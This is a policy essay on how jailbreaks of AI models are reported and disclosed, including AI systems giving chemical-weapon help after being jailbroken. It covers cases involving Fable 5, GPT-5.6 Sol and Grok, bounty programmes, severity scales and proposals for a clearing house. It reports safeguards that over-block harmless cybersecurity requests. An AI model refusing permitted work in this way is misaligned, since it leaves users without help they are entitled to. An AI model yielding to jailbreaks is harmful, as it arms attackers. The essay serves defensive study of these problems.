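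OpenAI published the results in the system card on 9 July, the day it launched the model. The card says that AISI found jailbreaks, how quickly it found them and what kind of misuse they allowed, but doesn't describe the methods. OpenAI kept information that might help attackers in a more detailed internal report. The card says that by launch OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported, which is weaker than saying it had fixed them all. It also says that AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

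The card gives no dates for AISI's reports, so the time from report to repair is unknown. Four private testing companies had access from 3 June, just over five weeks before launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

Such a repair can stop a particular jailbreak, as one result from OpenAI's own automated search shows. When OpenAI turned blocking off, Sol completed 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks using the best universal jailbreak from that search, close to the 83.6 per cent it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, Sol completed 10.0 per cent using the same jailbreak, and after OpenAI strengthened them it completed none. That result covers only one attack, and AISI was finding others in the same system. This fits the earlier evidence that developers can block a known technique much more easily than its variants.

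Stricter guardrails also affected ordinary users. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this inconveniences people with harmless requests. These users can send a blocked request to a less capable model instead. It is impossible to tell how much AISI's findings contributed to the extra strictness.

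The public also had to wait for the model, which OpenAI gave only to a small group of government-vetted partners from 26 June. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request, and officials cleared a wider one on 8 July, according to *Policy Pulse*. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent because it keeps new tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The available accounts do not attribute the delay to AISI's jailbreaks.

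### Rich Barton-Cooper's unanswered report

The least visible case began in August 2025, when Rich Barton-Cooper was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a research tool to help people detect AI systems that misbehave. In early September he found that part of the tool, with small changes, worked as a universal jailbreak. He got it to work reliably on one model in two or three hours, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried.

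That month he began notifying the developers he could find a way to reach. In October he emailed xAI (now called SpaceXAI), the company behind Grok, at its address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the message contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

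They do not report how long each of the other developers took to respond, but they write that getting attention usually required a personal contact on the right team. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has many such contacts. Even so, the companies dispute how serious its findings are and set their own timetables for fixing the problems.

In 2026 Barton-Cooper published a general description of the jailbreak and its success rates on 23 models, but not the prompt. He offered a fuller report to AI companies and government testing institutes that asked for one. He acknowledged that even a list of success rates helps attackers choose which models to try, but thought it would also put pressure on the companies whose models did badly.

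Newer versions of Grok resisted the jailbreak much better than those Barton-Cooper had tested in 2025. xAI may have read his email and quietly fixed the problem, or its general work on safeguards may have helped. If the company had acknowledged his report, he would have known which explanation was right and whether he could safely publish more.

No misuse of this jailbreak is known, but a company could not have searched its logs for misuse unless someone there had read the report. The account comes entirely from Barton-Cooper, who has used his experience to argue that companies should set up better reporting systems.

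### What the four cases can establish

| Case | First to hear | What became public | Response | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | US officials; unclear when Anthropic heard | The technique, including its wording | Withdrawal in about a day, repair in 19 days | 18 days offline; more false alarms |
| Pliny's claim about Fable 5 | Everyone | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | A rebuttal within days | A review of recent use |
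| AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | That universal jailbreaks existed and what they allowed | Repairs before launch, with more jailbreaks expected | Testing time; part of the extra strictness |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak | Developers he could reach | A general description and success rates | From xAI, an automated message | Unknown |

The seriousness of the jailbreak does not explain these differences. The harshest response followed Amazon's finding, which Anthropic and Moussouris considered minor, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol after AISI had broken it in every round. *Policy Pulse* calls AISI's finding arguably worse than Amazon's. Barton-Cooper had evidence that a jailbreak produced help with chemical weapons, but could not get a person at xAI to reply.

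Access to decision-makers fits the pattern better. Amazon's chief executive could speak directly to senior officials, and AISI had a standing arrangement with OpenAI, while Barton-Cooper had only an email address to write to. A good reporting system would make these differences matter less, because reviewers would assess every jailbreak the same way, whoever found it. CNAS recommended such a process for the US government while Fable was still offline, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting a shared severity scale.

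The government's explanation was that Mythos was more dangerous than other models. An administration official told Axios in June that no other model posed the same threat, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Some test results support this. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that AISI used to test hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol never finished one of the two on which OpenAI reports results, though the two pairs of networks may not be the same. The explanation also depends on what a jailbreak might have unlocked, since, according to Anthropic, Amazon's technique had not exposed any capability that weaker models lacked.

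Even that does not explain why the government acted when it did. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company said in Dawn that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Officials apparently decided on Friday that a jailbreak risk they had accepted on Tuesday was no longer acceptable.

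Politics may have played a part. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, although Sacks denied any connection. There is only one example of each kind of response, so nobody can separate the effects of politics, the model's abilities and who made the report.

A few cases can disprove general claims. Barton-Cooper's experience shows that a private report does not always lead to a reply, let alone a known fix. The GPT-5.6 tests show that a developer can work with expert testers for several rounds and still launch a model in which those testers expect to find more jailbreaks.

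These four cases can't show how often any of these things happen. All four are public for unusual reasons: a government shut down a famous product, a well-known jailbreaker sought attention, a company described its testing in a launch document, and a researcher with a public platform decided to write about being ignored. Outsiders hear nothing when a developer fixes a reported problem within days and the finder is bound by a confidentiality agreement, or when a finder gives up or sells the jailbreak. We therefore can't tell whether a typical report goes better or worse than these did.

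Barton-Cooper says that Pliny later posted a jailbreak built on a similar idea, which the two had reached independently. Every technique in Barton-Cooper's version had already been published, so others could combine them too. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that there are also many jailbreaks to find, since fixes made in one round did not stop testers from finding more in the next. Rescorla expected a large supply to make rediscovery rare, but jailbreaks can evidently be rediscovered even when there are many to find.

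The cases provide almost no evidence on whether publication helps attackers. The wording of the Fable jailbreak appeared in the press on a known date, but it was an ordinary programming request, so a search of Anthropic's logs for copies would mostly return requests from programmers doing their normal work. The model was also offline when the news broke.

The episode may also have affected companies' willingness to share information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told reporters that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. OpenAI published AISI's findings eight days after Fable's return, which suggests that the order had not stopped all disclosure. However, OpenAI had received permission for the wider release the day before it published them.

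## What papers, policies and reporting programmes disclose, and to whom

Amazon, AISI, Pliny and Barton-Cooper each decided for themselves whom to tell about a jailbreak. Researchers who write papers on jailbreaks face the same decision and often explain it in an ethics statement. AI companies use the terms of their reporting programmes to set out what they want reported and what the finder may say afterwards.

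### What researchers publish and withhold

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* has one of the more cautious release policies and explains it in unusual detail. Anyone can read its methods, scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judge and the results for each subject averaged across all eight models. MLCommons withholds the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks it used because it fears that this material would help attackers and that developers would train on it.

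MLCommons also withholds each model's results on individual subjects. It publishes each model's overall result and the models' average result on weapons, but not which model gave the most help with weapons. It treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the most likely one. It does not expect ever to publish more than the averages for indiscriminate weapons. Child-safety experts advised that organisations working against child sexual exploitation could use each model's results on that subject, so MLCommons plans to publish them once it can attach reliable margins of error.

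Most readers have to take the results on trust, because MLCommons has so far mentioned only one outside review of the attack code, by one of its member organisations.

AISI was similarly careful with the automated attack it developed in February 2026. It gave the companies whose systems it had tested at least six weeks' notice before publication, according to the impact statement in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI's help. AISI published the paper after the notice period, while the companies were still working on countermeasures.

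AISI released no attack strings or code, and left significant details out of its account of the method. To test whether this was enough to prevent replication, it then watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, and concluded that they would have needed substantial further research. Such a check is valuable because someone who already knows the missing details can't easily judge how hard they are to guess. The result would be more informative if AISI had said how many engineers took part and how long they tried.

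*ADVERSA* withholds its successful prompts, and its author notified no company, on the grounds that the attacks exploited no new technical weakness. These decisions are somewhat inconsistent. If the exact wording would give attackers practical help that the published literature does not, developers could presumably have used it too, and sending it to them would have taken little effort.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes an attack on AI agents, comes closer to the practice in software security. The researchers notified every affected model provider and the makers of four browser agents and two detectors, and gave each a defence. Each notice began a 90-day embargo, which the researchers extend if a company is still working on a fix. The paper contains one example of each family of attack, and other researchers can request the complete set after the embargo. The researchers published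 the full defence immediately so that nobody would have to wait for it.

Other teams release much more. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) argues that defenders need attack features and prompt templates to understand how attacks get past current filters. Its researchers shared a database of both after sending technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, and they were still in discussions with the companies when they submitted the paper. Because those companies already had the reports, the argument is strongest for defenders who did not, such as small firms with their own guardrails, but attackers can use the templates too.

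*Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak that was already public and compares its wording with the tactics of coercive control in abusive relationships. Its authors say they could not have made their argument without including the text. They named the jailbreak's writer because he publicly takes credit for it. They judged that people who write jailbreaks already had the prompt and that security researchers had hardly studied it, so publishing it would mainly help the researchers.

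JailbreakBench, a shared test for comparing attacks and defences, discloses the most. According to MLCommons, JailbreakBench's organisers require anyone who submits results to release the underlying material openly so that others can reproduce the work. This makes false or careless claims easier to catch than with MLCommons' own benchmark, and it also gives every attacker and developer a copy of the test.

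Researchers who publish attacks on guardrails mostly agree that developers should be told about a new attack first. They disagree about what to release to everyone else, and several release sensitive material only on request. This works reasonably well for an organisation with staff to vet requests and legal agreements for recipients to sign, but an academic working alone has few ways to check who sent an email asking for a set of jailbreaks.

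### What the companies accept and what they keep confidential

AI companies have no common practice for disclosure. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, if they work at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private programmes for particular kinds of harm.

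The most important of these programmes is OpenAI's biology bounty. It began as a temporary programme for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, offering $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to five forbidden questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made it permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

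As of May 2026, Anthropic's biology programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gives participants free access to the model for testing, according to the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to discuss any jailbreak, including one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may store and publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit.

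Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, opened after the Fable 5 shutdown, accepts reports from anyone without requiring an NDA, but does not pay for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that people who find a weakness may publish it once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

| Programme | Who can report | Reward | What the finder may publish |
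|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Findings are under an NDA |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and they took part |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Anyone | None | The findings, at an agreed time |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to government pressure over Fable 5, not to the severity of the risks. The timing supports their explanation, but there is also a reasonable case for more secrecy in biology. Defenders can repair software after a jailbreak helps someone attack it, but nobody can recall a pathogen. Since fixes for jailbreaks often miss variants, even an account of a fixed jailbreak may help someone find the next one. That could justify keeping the technique secret indefinitely, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a finder from revealing that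 a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it.

The NDAs may also stop researchers from warning other companies. If Barton-Cooper had submitted his jailbreak to one company's bounty programme, it would have been legally unclear whether he could tell the other affected companies about it. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with its product, especially with no guarantee of payment.

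Researchers who refuse to sign have few other options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a person outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That seems slightly too strong, because Anthropic's January 2026 help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, offers a form on which anyone can report a universal jailbreak related to biological threats. But the form does not cover other subjects, and researchers may not know about it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* says its team, which got little response from Anthropic's user-safety address that spring, found no other way to report a jailbreak.

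Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for such a long-term problem and relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but cannot describe the method that produced it. Google does not acknowledge when a user marks an answer as unsafe, and does not promise to act when a user reports one as illegal.

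Google's argument has some merit, because its staff would learn little from many prompts that differ only in wording. That is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify ignoring a report of a universal one. Even if a lasting fix takes years, Google could block the reported technique in the meantime and check its logs for people who had used it.

Payouts also show researchers which problems a company wants them to work on. Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) that OpenAI raised its top payout for exceptional critical findings to that amount in November. This is more than three times the payout for a universal biology jailbreak.

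### Grading a jailbreak

Companies that receive many reports need a way to rank them, and so do governments deciding whether to act. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic and its partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a real attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower.

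The proposal from CNAS also uses four axes, but only some of them match.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
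| Does it last through long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working while the model acts as an agent for hours. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol would rate highly on depth. CNAS also covers every kind of harm, whereas Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. But CNAS gives no scores or formula, so two officials could agree on all the facts about a jailbreak but disagree about how serious it was.

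Publishing a jailbreak raises its score by making it easier to discover. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept confidential goes from zero to the maximum on the discoverability axis once the researcher posts it online, although the model and the jailbreak have not changed.

The draft is unclear about a jailbreak that is easy to find but that its finder has kept confidential. One rule implies it should get the maximum because it might as well be public, while another implies it should get zero because a trusted person is keeping it secret. The first rule is safer because one person's silence is poor evidence that nobody else has the technique. Barton-Cooper and Pliny, for example, reached similar jailbreaks independently.

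Public knowledge can also lower a jailbreak's score. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new and dangerous capability. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is zero. Scoring then stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however widely people have shared it.

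Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its score by making the technique easier to get, while publishing what it unlocks lowers the score by making the technique less useful. A rival company can also lower the score by releasing a model that does the same work without a jailbreak. Based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, Amazon's jailbreak would score zero or close to it for capability gain. That score may well be right, but the company that lost its product over the jailbreak also led the drafting of the scale.

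The Log4Shell example would be a misleading model for biology. Once a software flaw is public, the software's owners can patch it, so the knowledge loses most of its value to attackers. Information about a weapon doesn't become harmless in this way. Anthropic's draft also gives most weight to the risk of helping experts, because a capable hacker can do more damage than a beginner. For biological weapons, people worry at least as much about a model that makes a beginner competent, even if everything it explains is already in a library.

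### Legal protection for people who look for jailbreaks

Testing a guardrail usually means asking a model for things its maker's rules forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, take legal action. In 2025 more than 30 AI researchers proposed that companies give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. Shayne Longpre, the lead author, said in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people kept flaws secret because they feared a ban or prosecution. Others told only one company about a flaw that might affect many, or posted it on X.

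The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that a company will not punish research done in good faith and within stated limits. Such promises are common in software security, but they may not protect people who test for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promise covers. A company can protect this research without paying for it. In 2024 OpenAI did not pay for reports of problems with a model's answers under its rules on Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty platform, but it still extended safe harbour to people who studied such problems under its policy.

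A safe harbour can prevent much of the abuse by criminals posing as researchers if it sets conditions, such as reporting jailbreaks promptly, keeping harmful answers private and not using them. Anthropic's biology bounty also gives participants a separate version of the model for their tests, which makes it easier to tell authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

A company cannot promise immunity from criminal law, and possessing images of child sexual abuse is illegal in many places, even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues examined 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026), and only one gave reporters guidance about this. Laws sometimes exempt research, as American copyright rules do for some security testing, but those exemptions are limited.

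### A single place to report

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Most had no question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to prioritise them.

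A person whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors, so they built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that produces one report for many recipients. The user first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The user can then download the report or send it to selected companies, agencies and databases.

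FLARE-AI makes reports easier to send but cannot ensure that anyone reads them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to follow up on reports. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which since 1988 has received reports of software flaws, helped the affected companies fix them and published advisories afterwards. Under this arrangement, a company cannot suppress a finding indefinitely by ignoring it.

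An equivalent for jailbreaks would check who submitted each report, grade it by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a reward from company contributions and help them publish. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long its maker took to fix them.

CNAS proposes that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, receive reports, reproduce each attack, try variants on other companies' models and decide what to tell the public. Officials would then match the response to the severity, from asking for a fix to allowing access only to verified users or, at the extreme, cutting off public access.

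Neither proposal transfers easily from software to language models. CERT's embargo can end when a patch is ready, but if variants of a jailbreak still work, people could disagree indefinitely about whether it has been fixed. Ending the embargo on a set date, as in *Voluntary Servitude*, avoids that dispute. Open-weight models need a separate rule, because no embargo is long enough for them. For those models, a clearing house could publish that a jailbreak exists and how severe it is, but keep the method private.

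In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies for simpler changes. An NDA could cover harmful answers and complete prompts but let finders publish a general account after a fix or a set period. It could also let them warn governments and other companies. Companies could also publish the standard they use to judge reports and allow appeals to an outside expert.

### Objections to shared reporting

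The most practical objection is the time it would take to sort reports, because an open inbox would attract screenshots of rude answers, copies of old prompts and claims that nobody can reproduce. People who find flaws want a short form, but the staff who receive reports want the exact model, version and means of access. The means of access matters because Claude, for example, behaves differently on its own website and inside another company's product. FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups, with a short compulsory core and optional detail. A published severity standard would also help, because people could see before submitting a report that a minor finding would not count.

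Companies could reduce the work further by accepting only reliable attacks, as OpenAI does by requiring a prompt injection to succeed half the time. For jailbreaks, a threshold that high would exclude some serious findings, because an attacker can keep retrying a technique that usually fails.

Legal liability may make companies not want reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help someone prove negligence. They suggest this as one explanation for companies' silence, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak for that reason. A clearing house would weaken this incentive because it would keep a dated copy of each report, whether or not the company replied. A company that had received a warning and done nothing would probably look worse in court than one that had acted on it.

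Leaks are harder to deal with. Each additional recipient is another organisation that attackers might break into or whose employees might talk. If each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a jailbreak before it was fixed, the risk of a leak would be about 2 per cent with two recipients and 18 per cent with 20. Longpre and colleagues reduce the danger by not storing reports on FLARE-AI's own servers. But when a report names a particular model, the tool suggests sending it to incident databases and coordinating bodies as well as the developer. The finder of an unfixed universal jailbreak would do better to send it only to organisations that can fix it.

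A clearing house would have to store jailbreaks so that its staff could test them. This would make it an unusually attractive target for attackers, so it would need correspondingly strong security. But jailbreaks can also leak under the present arrangement, because someone whose report a company ignores may post the jailbreak on X or sell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that a lack of well-paid legitimate channels encourages sales to criminals.

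Under current bounty programmes, the developer decides how serious a jailbreak is, often by a standard that finders cannot see. Anthropic's terms reserve the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a motive to rate jailbreaks as less serious. A government can be more independent, but it may have its own disputes with the company, as critics of the Fable 5 order suspected. A clearing house that depends on AI companies for funding would also face pressure.

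Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose making bias in companies' grading visible. If an outside expert overruled a company's grading, the company's leaders would have to approve any decision to reject that ruling, and the number of rejections would appear in published statistics. This would not settle individual disputes, but over a year or two it would show which companies kept grading findings lower than independent experts did. Experts would also need enough access to reproduce the jailbreaks, and companies currently control that access.

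### What to publish about defences

Researchers and companies are often more willing to publish a defence than an attack. *Voluntary Servitude* releases the defence to everyone immediately and the attacks later. This is sensible if the defence remains useful against attackers who have read it. Many of the published defences tested in experiments did not, so the case for immediate release depends on whether the researchers have tested the defence against someone who knows how it works.

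Anthropic published the rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in July 2026, with lists of examples. The classifiers should always block work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. They should also block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems, because they cannot determine whether the user has permission. The rules allow searching for software flaws in principle if other widely available models could find the same flaws, but Anthropic blocks much of this work as a safety margin. The classifiers should allow routine work such as fixing known bugs.

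Publishing these rules lets security professionals tell whether a refusal was intended or a mistake, and ask for different access. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes three tiers of verified access, for defensive work, authorised attacks, and research on critical infrastructure or the most severe techniques. People who report jailbreaks need the rules too, because they can't show that a guardrail failed without knowing what it should have blocked. Outsiders can also dispute the rules, for instance over whether penetration testing should be blocked.

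Disclosing this also helps attackers, who learn which neighbouring requests Anthropic intends to allow and which kinds of work these classifiers ignore, such as fraud that involves no malicious software. An impostor can learn from the three access tiers what sort of professional to imitate.

Anthropic's published lists describe only broad kinds of work, and leave out the training examples and the threshold for blocking a suspicious request. More exact rules would probably help attackers more, as the Persona Guardrail experiment suggested. MLCommons similarly publishes the rules and error rates of its automated judge, but shares the component models, prompts and thresholds only with authorised reviewers. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as readers remember that published rules describe what a classifier is supposed to do. They need test results to find out what it actually does,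 and Anthropic doesn't allow its bounty participants to share details of the classifiers they attack.

Downloadable guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma help small firms but also let attackers test their methods in private. Researchers can measure how many harmless messages these models block, look for languages in which they fail and publish the results without asking permission. But if someone finds a serious weakness, the developer cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

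Attackers can practise in private on their own copy of a free guard model. A firm can make that practice less useful by retraining the model on its own examples, since the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed seldom worked on a different model. A retrained copy would probably protect less well than a different model, but better than an unmodified one. The firm could also limit repeated attempts and keep its blocking threshold private. The firms that benefit most from a free guard model often lack the staff to retrain it, and many will run it without changes.
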